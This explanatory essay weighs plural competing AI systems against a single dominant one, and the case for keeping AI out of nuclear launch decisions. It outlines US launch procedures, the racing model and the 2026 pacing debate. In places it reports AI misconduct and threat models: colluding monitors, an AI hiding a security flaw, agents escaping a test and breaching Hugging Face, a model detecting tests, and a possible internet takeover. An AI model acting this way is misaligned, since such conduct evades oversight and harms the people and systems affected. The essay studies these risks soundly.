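# Competing AI systems as a safety strategy, and keeping AI from direct control of nuclear weapons

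## The two claims and the terms they rest on

Two claims about how to avoid catastrophe recur in debates on artificial intelligence and security. The first is that a world with many capable AI systems, under different owners and able to restrain one another, is safer than a world dominated by a single system. Ramez Naam's *Two AI Futures to Choose From* describes these worlds as "Plural" and "Singleton" futures. In the Singleton future, safety depends on the design of one superhuman system, and on its builders being both trustworthy and the first to finish. In the Plural future, safety comes from broad access to many models and from the checks and balances among them. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe the same choice in terms from international relations. In a unipolar outcome, one artificial superintelligence shapes the future, while in a multipolar outcome several do,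 by cooperating or fighting. They tentatively judge the multipolar outcome to be safer.

The other claim is that no AI should have the power to order the use of nuclear weapons. This would not rule out AI elsewhere in nuclear command, though Chris McGuire, who worked on the question at the White House, complains in the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Nukes and AI* that people misstate it as a complete ban. He wants AI used in early warning and detection, with only the decision to use the weapons reserved for the president. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, seven nuclear-armed states, including Russia and China, have expressed support for human control, though in varying terms.

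Both claims are meant to prevent a mistake that nobody could undo. No one can recall or disarm a US missile after launch, and an AI system that had outgrown every rival might be just as hard to remove. Both proposals try to keep the outcome from depending on one thing, but supporters of competing AI would add more AI systems, while opponents of AI launch authority insist on involving a person. Someone who holds both views therefore needs to explain why AI systems could restrain each other in the world at large but not at the moment of launch.

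### Single points of failure

A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone brings down the whole system. A family's only car key is one, because without it they can't drive the car. The usual solution is redundancy, which means having several components that can each do the same job, so that one can fail without harm. Examples include a spare car key and a hospital generator that starts when the mains power fails.

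Redundancy protects less when the backups share a weakness. A backup generator in the basement, for example, may flood along with the main switchboard. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because they share a flaw, an input or an environment. Another problem arises only when the components have something like aims. An auditor who shares stolen money with the bookkeeper is able to do the job but useless as a check. AI systems could similarly collude, which means cooperating with each other against the aims of the people who set them to work or to check one another.

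Singleton is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be an AI, but a world government without rivals would also qualify. A small-scale analogy is a company town where one employer owns the houses and pays the constable. Plural AI is more like a town with many employers, none of which can run it alone.

Many running programs may amount to only a few independent AI systems. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, interviewed by Rodriguez, imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. He counts all these copies as about ten minds.

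### A launch decision, minute by minute

The United States is the best documented case. Its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, people, links and procedures through which nuclear forces receive warnings and orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. They all serve the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to a separate Congressional Research Service briefing on launch authority, neither Congress nor the military can overrule that order.

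Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, estimated what would happen minute by minute if Russia fired its land-based missiles at the United States. The table follows his timeline in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019). The timeline is an outsider's estimate, not an official schedule.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust and send the data to warning teams |
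| 4 | The teams report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4 to 9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and dial in the advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the teams confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
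| 17 to 17.5 | The president states a choice and proves his identity |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon war room writes and transmits the order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews check the order's codes, set targets and unlock the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

The assessment stage relies partly on human judgement. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study requested by Congress, describes analysts who interpret the sensor data and ask whether an attack makes sense given the international situation. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, that junior officers on a conference call try to establish what is happening before more senior people join, and that the president joins last. He said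 the president would join almost at once if the warning were of a massive surprise attack.

The president chooses from a book of prepared strike options, which a military aide keeps close by at all times in a briefcase known as the football. A former aide compared the simplified list to a breakfast menu at Denny's. The president may also ask for a strike that isn't on the list. Planners can put together a small one fairly quickly, but a large one with entirely new objectives would take too long. Advisers may object, but they have no veto. General Mark Milley, then the president's chief military adviser, told Congress that he was in the chain of communication, not the chain of command.

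The president authenticates the order by reading a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". The code shows only that the speaker is the president. It doesn't fire anything, though this is a common misunderstanding. The codes that unlock the missiles are in the order itself, an encrypted message of about 150 characters that also gives the strike plan and the launch time. Land-based missiles could fire about two minutes after crews receive the message, according to Knight-Boyle, and submarines would be ready in about 15.

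Estimates of the time left for thinking vary widely. Blair gives the president about seven minutes, the Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives two or three at best. Missiles from a submarine near the coast might arrive in half the time of missiles from Russian territory, which would leave less time for every stage.

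Chambers and colleagues object to the picture of a conveyor belt from alarm to launch. In their account, officials would go back and forth between working out what had happened and working out what to do, and a launch order would be a possible result but not the expected one. The time available might be hours or days. A president can also wait for the warheads to land before deciding, since US missile submarines at sea would very probably survive. If the president raises the subject himself, with no attack under way, there is no deadline. The table therefore describes only one scenario, the one Cold War planners designed the system around.

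### Two rules that rely on independent checks

The two-person rule requires at least two people to be present at many stages of operating and maintaining nuclear weapons, according to the reference site The President and the Bomb. For example, the Titan II, a retired US missile, would launch only if two keys were turned at the same time. According to a passage quoted in *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018), the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both.

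Launching today's land-based missiles also requires votes from their crews. Knight-Boyle describes squadrons of 50 missiles with five launch crews of two officers each. A crew casts one vote when both its officers turn their keys, and two votes launch the missiles. The launch would therefore go ahead even if three crews, or six of the ten officers, refused. This arrangement serves both parts of the Department of Defense's requirement that a weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never otherwise. Pairing the officers serves the "never", because one rogue officer cannot cast a vote. Having more crews than necessary serves the "always", because the order goes through even if some crews are dead or unwilling.

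None of this restrains the president. An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes the legal or political authority to launch from the physical ability to do so. The two-person rule divides the ability, which makes it hard for anyone below the president to launch without an order but does not protect against a mistaken order from the president. Wellerstein (2020) notes that in practically every nuclear-armed state, the authority to order nuclear use appears to rest with a single head of state.

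Dual phenomenology applies the same thinking to evidence. Before warning officers treat a signal as a real threat, they need confirmation from two independent sources that work on different physical principles. Infrared satellites register the heat of a rocket engine. Radar stations send out radio waves and pick up the echo from an object in flight. Sunlight glinting off a cloud might fool a heat sensor but should leave a radar untroubled. If each kind of sensor gave a false alarm on one day in a hundred, and for unrelated reasons, both would do so on the same day only once in ten thousand days. (The figures are invented, and the sum depends entirely on the words "for unrelated reasons".)

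There are two qualifications. First, the second source may report when the president is already weighing options. On Blair's schedule, the satellites report in the first minute and the radars between the tenth and the fifteenth. Knight-Boyle points out that the president could decide to launch before the ground systems had anything more to report. Second, the two sources stop being independent once their data are combined in a shared computer. In 1979 a training tape simulating a Soviet attack ended up in a live US warning computer. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, observes that a realistic training tape contains all the sensor data one would expect from a real attack, so agreement between the sensors would not have proved that the attack was real. People recognised the alarm as false before it required a presidential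 decision.

### Where AI could enter the chain

Military usage distinguishes systems by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself, but a person may step in to stop it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene. As a rough parallel, a bank transfer that waits for the customer's approval has a human in the loop, while a direct debit that goes out unless the customer cancels it has one on the loop. People discussing automated retaliation usually cite the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, nicknamed Dead Hand.

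Launch authority is the power to order the use of nuclear weapons. It is distinct from decision support, which is AI that gathers, filters or interprets information for a human who decides. A president whose whole picture of an attack came from software would still have full launch authority. How much control that gave the president in practice would depend partly on automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

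AI could be used at nearly every stage of the chain. During detection and assessment, it could combine readings from many sensors and look for the pattern of an attack. At the briefing, it could present the results to the president. In 2019, when Chambers and colleagues wrote, a president under extreme time pressure would probably have learned of the situation by voice or video call, and the Air Force was leading work on a decision-support tool to improve this. AI could also help draw up the options. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the US National Security Council, suggested to ChinaTalk that it might identify targets that matter less to the president's objective or that other weapons have already destroyed. All of these uses are decision support, no matter how much they influence the president's choice.

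The president's decision comes next, and software that made it would hold launch authority. The claim about nuclear weapons is that AI should be kept out of this step. In later stages, AI might help check that a message is genuine, a function Congress had in mind when it declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. AI might also guide the weapons. Vaddi imagines a president about thirty years from now who approves a strike option once, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find their own targets. He says no US nuclear delivery system works that way today.

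Outside a crisis, the uses of AI are more routine, such as predicting which missile parts are about to fail or plotting a cruise missile's route in advance. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that even auto-complete in the word processor an officer uses to type a report about warheads is, strictly speaking, AI in nuclear command and control. The public does not know how far any country has gone beyond such uses.

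## The case for many competing AI systems

The case for many competing AI systems usually starts from politics. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, moved to the United States from Egypt, then a dictatorship, when he was three. His father did not realise how much the Egyptian government had lied to him until he could read uncensored books in America. In *Plural AI* (2026), an interview with the publication Superalignment, Naam repeats another researcher's observation that people from dictatorships tend to fear the concentration of power over AI far more than its spread.

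Naam concedes that a world with many competing AI systems will have accidents, malicious use and unintended side effects, and he compares its messiness to that of democracy. But he thinks the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments, while the fear of concentrated power is based on more than a century of history. He therefore argues that anyone who wants to give up on having many competing systems needs extremely strong evidence, not hypotheticals.

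Naam considers AI an information technology, more like the printing press than nuclear weapons. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI warned that presses could spread serious evils along with useful books, and concluded that the Church had to keep full control of them. Naam thinks the pope was right to fear for the Church, since Martin Luther soon used printing to spread his theses across Germany, but wrong to fear for the world.

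A lot depends on the comparison with nuclear weapons. One reader answered Naam's essay by asking him to picture a world with a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The economist Kaushik Basu, in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, accepts the nuclear analogy but still opposes monopoly. He points out that atomic bombs were used in war only when the United States alone had them, and that restraint took hold after the Soviet Union and a few others built their own. He thinks the same logic may apply to AI. This is one historical case, and it supports a handful of rivals at most, since few people would credit the nuclear peace to wide ownership of the bomb.

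Naam regards several competing closed developers as much less risky than a single laboratory, and open weights as a further gain. Weights are the billions of numerical settings that make up a trained model. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* explains that when a developer releases them, organisations with enough computing power and expertise can download, run and modify the model. Naam's argument could still hold in a weaker form if open weights were banned, but it would be harder to defend if the market tended towards one winner. He thinks it doesn't, because language models don't lock customers in the way an operating system does. A firm that drops Windows has to replace its software and retrain its staff, whereas switching chatbots can cost almost nothing.

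Naam would change his mind if he believed that an AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. That test is fair in principle but awkward for open weights. A company can switch off a closed model if it proves dangerous, but nobody can recall the copies of a released one, so the evidence that convinced Naam might come too late to be useful.

### Four ways competition might protect people

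"Competition makes AI safer" can mean several things, and they don't all require the same conditions.

One argument for competition is that it limits the power of those who own AI. If a single company had the only AI capable of running a bank or planning a military campaign, it could set any terms it liked, and nobody would have comparable means to resist it. If it had rivals, customers could leave, and courts, newspapers and opposition parties could get capable AI elsewhere. This argument doesn't depend on the AI misbehaving, because an AI that always obeyed its owner would make a bad owner more dangerous. Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns that the field is already narrowing. He writes that training a new version of a leading model costs billions of dollars, and that the universities behind many of the original breakthroughs essentially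 cannot get access to the most advanced systems.

Competition might also provide redundancy. If every hospital in a country used the same model to check prescriptions, and that model missed a dangerous combination of drugs, patients in all of them would be at risk. With several models, the flaw would affect only some hospitals, unless the models shared it, and there is evidence that models share many of their errors. The same reasoning applies to outages and refusals. Open weights offer extra protection, according to Armilla's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*. A business that runs its own copy of a model no longer has to worry that the original developer will withdraw it, raise the price or change the rules of use, though the business may still depend on others for chips, cloud services and security updates.

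Another hope is that competing developers will expose faults in each other's systems. Naam would like the whole community to "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". Developers have a commercial reason to do so, since revealing a flaw in a competitor's product helps them sell their own.

The AIs themselves might also have reasons to disclose what they find. In Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky gives the example of an AI that discovers a security hole in widely used software. If it has aims of its own, it might keep the hole secret to use later. But an AI trained only to find and patch such holes, and rewarded for nothing else, would lose its reward by keeping quiet. If several AIs do this work, and each scores well only by finding holes that the others missed, each has even less reason to keep quiet, because another AI may report the hole anyway.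 It helps if the AIs differ enough that none can confidently predict what the others will do.

Karnofsky's argument differs from Naam's because one company could build all of these AIs. He offers the idea as one hope among several, and it would fail if the AIs coordinated against people or if people could not follow the AIs' disputes. Separate ownership still has some benefit, because a company that tests only its own products may prefer not to publish what it finds.

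Wide access might also help defenders. The person who looks after a small town's water system needs to find its weaknesses before an attacker does, and can't do so with tools that only a few approved firms may use. Naam calls democratisation the best way to equip such people. He expects software defence to win in the long term but intrusions to get worse first, because attackers adapt quickly and defenders are slower to deploy new tools. He notes that many current attacks come from people who trick closed commercial models into ignoring their safety rules. Closed models therefore don't keep AI away from attackers, but open ones may still be worse, since a company can at least close an attacker's account or fix the weakness that the attacker exploited.

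The alternative to many competing AI systems is to rely on a few rich firms for defense. Myers writes in *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI* that companies such as Apple spent heavily on security talent to assure users that their products were safe. Many people in the field thought this worked well enough, and the leading AI laboratories now have a similar arrangement with their in-house safety teams, but Myers doubts that it suits AI.

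### The Pentagon and its one supplier

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense ran into the problem of depending on a single AI company. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to sign a contract unless the department promised not to use the company's technology for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, told CNBC in March that officials had realised "we are dependent on this one provider", and that the provider wanted to insert its policy preferences in the middle of an operation.

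The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain threat, which would have forced many large companies, including Amazon, Google and Nvidia, to cut business ties with it. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge ruled in its favour, calling the Pentagon's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The administration then appeared to soften. *Reason* suggests this may be because Anthropic's new model, Mythos, was so good at exploiting security holes that the government wanted the company's help against cyberattacks.

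Meanwhile the Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in February that he thought the company shared Anthropic's red lines, and he gave assurances that the prohibitions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons remained in place. But the contract allows the Pentagon to use the technology for "all lawful purposes" and forbids the disputed uses only where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control.

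This is a simple example of redundancy, in which the buyer's only supplier said no and the buyer found another. But Anthropic's refusal was itself a check on a powerful institution, and the presence of a rival made it easier to get around. Competition stops one company from dictating terms to a government, and for the same reason stops it from holding out for better terms unless its rivals hold out too. Open weights would weaken the check further, because a government running its own copy of a model would have no supplier to refuse it.

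The supply chain label threatened plurality in another way, because a severe enough government punishment could eliminate a developer. Dean Ball, who wrote the first draft of the Trump administration's AI policy agenda, called it absurd to try to destroy what was arguably the most innovative AI company in the world.

### Brin, OpenAI, Buterin and Meta

A writer for the Foresight Institute traces the idea of using competing AI systems as a safeguard to *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. David Brin, a physicist and science fiction author, has done the most to develop it, and calls it reciprocal accountability. He argues that people have only ever restrained the powerful by setting them against each other under rules, as in markets, elections, science and courts, where opposing lawyers are best placed to catch each other's tricks.

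Brin applies this to AI in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. He argues that humans will soon be too slow to notice when an AI cheats, so other AIs will have to do it. He wants AIs to be separate individuals "of relatively equal competitive strength". He rejects the three forms that people usually expect AI to take: AI run by a few giant institutions, which reminds him of feudalism; AI that copies itself everywhere, which he says would be chaos; and a single all-powerful AI, which he says would be a despot. Each individual AI would keep what he calls a Soul Kernel in a particular piece of hardware. The kernel would work rather like a driving licence, because people and other AIs could check it and refuse to do business with any AI that didn't have one. An AI that reported another's misdeeds might earn extra memory or processing power.

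Brin's version is more demanding than Naam's. Brin (2023) holds that AIs can't be rivals if a corporation controls them, so several closed laboratories would not satisfy him. He admits in the WIRED essay that he doesn't know whether his scheme would work, but in *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion*, Brin (2026) still calls competition between AIs under well-defined incentives "the only conceivable route" to a soft landing.

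Part of his reasoning is that nobody can make everyone stop. In Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, he recounts that biologists agreed to pause genetic engineering research in 1975, when the important players were few and knew one another. He doesn't see those conditions in AI. The safety researcher known as davidad once worked on a plan that assumed worldwide coordination, but he now considers that unachievable, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. He expects both rogue AI and a large quantity of aligned AI, and is building mathematical tools for the aligned AI to use.

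OpenAI's founders made a simpler argument in December 2015. Elon Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have AI superpowers. Altman added that most humans are good and together restrain the bad ones, and that many AIs could likewise stop the occasional bad actor. Neither asked for Brin's identity checks or rewards. They relied on good users outnumbering bad ones, which works only if a bad user can't do enormous damage before the others respond.

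The founders were less committed to openness in private. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, another founder, wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed, according to emails that OpenAI published in 2024. The company did become more closed, and Contrary Research's *The Openness of AI* describes the splits that followed. Altman has since moved partway back towards openness. He said in January 2025 that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source, as Neuron Makers' *Open Versus Closed* records, but ChatGPT remains a closed service. Musk took Altman to court over OpenAI, and The Contrarian's *The Triple Threat of Big AI* appeared in the second week of the trial in 2026. Musk's complaint that OpenAI abandoned its mission doesn't show whether he still thinks wide access is the best defence.

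Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is a more hesitant supporter. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* proposed "defensive acceleration", or speeding up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, ahead of those that help attackers. He wanted these defences to work without a central authority, but he never relied on competition alone. He doubted that a balance among many superintelligent AIs would be stable, partly because he had seen how hard it was to keep Ethereum decentralised. In January 2025 he renewed the proposal and added an emergency measure, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Later that year, in *I support it only if it's open source*, he argued that people who worry about a technology's effect on the balance of power should consider supporting it on condition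 that it is open source.

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, made a cultural argument for diverse AI assistants. In a 2024 remark quoted by the Millerman School, he said people need them for the same reason they need a diverse press. His argument concerns who shapes opinion, so it could be right even if AI systems never checked one another. He was still promoting open models in January 2025, when he took the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign that they were overtaking proprietary ones.

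In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued on security grounds that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to check bad actors. His argument requires well-behaved actors to be stronger than bad ones, whereas Brin wants rough equality. Zuckerberg qualified his support a year later, writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release. Meta was still among the first signers of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of July 2026. In November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The letter and the warning are compatible, but the warning is closer to the condition under which Naam says he would change his mind.

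The letter shows how far the argument has spread among companies. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August, according to Truthout, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, lists OpenAI among the later signers. The letter says closed models are not inherently safe, since they too can be "breached, misused, or fail". The argument may be sound, but the number of signatures is weak evidence for it, because many of the signers stand to make money from open models. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* notes that Dell sells the machines that open models run on and that several software firms benefit when capable models get cheaper.

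### What the position assumes

Competing AIs can check one another only if they are strong enough. If one pulled far ahead, the others might be unable to detect its deceptions or stop it, and it would become dominant without anyone having chosen that. This is a worry because, according to Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), developers make AI more intelligent by adding computing power, data and electricity, so the systems keep getting bigger and moving into larger data centres. The Contrarian adds that a small lead attracts users, whose conversations help to improve the next model. But the same article notes that DeepSeek came close to the US leaders in early 2025, at a reported tenth of the training cost.

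Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which takes no side on whether to allow open-weight models, estimates that the best open model is about six months behind the closed frontier. It says this gap has been steady for several years. If the closed models were safe, their developers would have those six months to warn everyone about a danger and prepare for it. A steady gap would be less reassuring if AI began to improve itself rapidly, because the leader might then gain more in six months than rivals could make up.

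The systems must also fail in different ways and not collude, and separate ownership guarantees neither. Companies can train their systems on much the same text with much the same methods, so the systems may fail in the same ways. AIs with different owners might also gain by cooperating against people, although the engineer Eric Drexler argues that developers can design against this.

Finally, people must be able to contain the harm once it has started. Naam's tolerance for accidents makes sense only if societies survive them and learn from them. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, supports him on this point. They expect people and organisations to keep control of advanced AI, and they consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent.

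In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The accident was containable, but perhaps only just. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that the agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, so somebody could have unplugged the machines as a last resort. The agents didn't copy themselves elsewhere or try to obtain other computers, but the article predicts that some eventually will, and will pay for their own computing. Stopping them would then depend largely on other AIs that were strong enough to do it and had not joined them.

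## The case against relying on competition

Someone can object to relying on competition without wanting a monopoly. The main objections are that rivalry makes developers careless, that more projects mean more chances of disaster, and that one system may pull far ahead and end the rivalry. In the worst case, competition would make the early years of advanced AI more dangerous and then disappear when people needed its protection.

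### Racing

A company that tests a new model for six months may lose customers to one that tests for six weeks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of skill between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses its safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For example, a team with skill 0.9 and safety 0.8 scores 0.1. It loses to a team with skill 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4 and has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

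Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e stands for enmity and ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success seems as bad to the team as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone.

In the simplest case, no team knows its own skill or its rivals'. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. Its AI also becomes slightly more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n with n teams. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. If μ and e are both 1, two teams produce a 50 per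 cent chance of disaster and five teams produce 80 per cent. Each team takes more risk when it has more rivals because it is less likely to win, and the danger of its own AI matters only if it does.

The results change if the teams know more. If each team knows only its own skill, strong teams can be careful, so only weak teams gamble. If everyone's skill is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows. The table applies the formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5. Dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the bottom of the skill range to the top when μ is 1, but only a fifth as much when μ is 5.

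| Whose skill a team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk. They lower it when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. When skill is public, extra teams always raise the risk, because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two.

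Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill. AI companies publish benchmark scores with every release, and Naam hopes that developers will examine each other's systems. Both practices reveal skill, so under this finding both could increase the danger. But secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

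The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured μ or e for real companies. A supporter of plural AI can also answer that the model describes a race to become a singleton, in which the first team to finish takes everything and no second AI exists to contain a disaster. If companies expect to share a market, coming second is tolerable and they have less reason to take risks. The racing objection is therefore strongest if one system can pull far ahead.

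Enmity between countries may be harder to reduce. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which expressed the view that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war. That view corresponds to an enmity above 1, which Armstrong's model leaves out. *Making AI safer is not impossible* (Hindustan Times) describes a more recent example, a viral WeChat post in which someone claiming to be a DeepSeek engineer compared superintelligence in Anthropic's hands to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

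### The dispute over pacing

At least one AI company has written competitive pressure into its safety rules. According to the podcast and research group 80,000 Hours, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. If every company had such a clause, one careless developer could lower standards across the industry, though the clause is understandable because a careful company can't protect anyone if it has no customers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

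The following month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

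Amodei doesn't want companies to stop training models. He wants them to take enough time to make each one safe, and he proposes three steps towards this:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, and would report incidents and broken promises.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments.
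- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk also endorsed the call. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test.

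A joint slowdown also has a legal problem. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less, and an agreement to improve AI more slowly looks similar, so Amodei says that companies would need a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that costly regulation would crush new companies while rich incumbents could afford to comply. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which could compromise Accenture's independence from the company it evaluates.

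In the race model, a company that slows down alone gives up its place without making its rivals any safer. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, missed this difficulty when he told companies that want to slow down to go ahead without waiting for anyone's permission. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has a better objection. He agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but he doubts that the industry should police itself, and he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that begins while one company is ahead may help that company stay ahead.

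Governments were less keen on a slowdown than the companies were. President Trump rejected one, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

Companies can still show restraint when it puts them at a disadvantage. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 and acknowledged that this hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. But 80,000 Hours describes OpenAI releasing its Astra model after outside testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

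Amodei believes competition can encourage restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he describes a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best if Anthropic leads, and that its lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

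The best pluralist reply is that common rules can slow a race without reducing the number of competitors. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argue for something like this. They want many companies to succeed, but each would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before moving past an agreed level of capability. Everyone would face the same delay, so careful companies would lose less ground to their rivals.

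Amodei cites aviation as a competitive industry with a strong safety culture, but Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points to the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Aviation regulators could ground the aircraft after the crashes, but no regulator has equivalent authority over AI. AI is also harder to inspect because a model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, as Astra could around half the time, according to 80,000 Hours. Limiting computing power would avoid the need to judge each model's safety, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of chips.

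### More projects, more chances of failure

Even careful developers might fail. Suppose each of n independent AI projects has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and a single catastrophe is enough to ruin everything. The chance that every project turns out well is (1 − p)^n, so the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 5 per cent, one project carries a risk of 5 per cent. Two together carry about 10 per cent, five about 23 per cent, and ten about 40 per cent. For five projects together to be as safe as one, each would have to cut its risk to about 1 per cent. Racing would instead raise each project's risk. If it rose from 5 to 8 per cent, the total for five would be 34 per cent.

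These values of p are only illustrations, but some people in the industry give high estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than one in ten, according to Hindustan Times. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast such odds with the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test. Some scientists had feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million.

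The same arithmetic applies to theft, because a spy who wants a dangerous model needs only one copy. If the spy had a 40 per cent chance of breaking into a single well-guarded government project, but a 25 per cent chance against each of four companies, the companies would be the better target, because the chance of breaking into at least one of them would be about 68 per cent.

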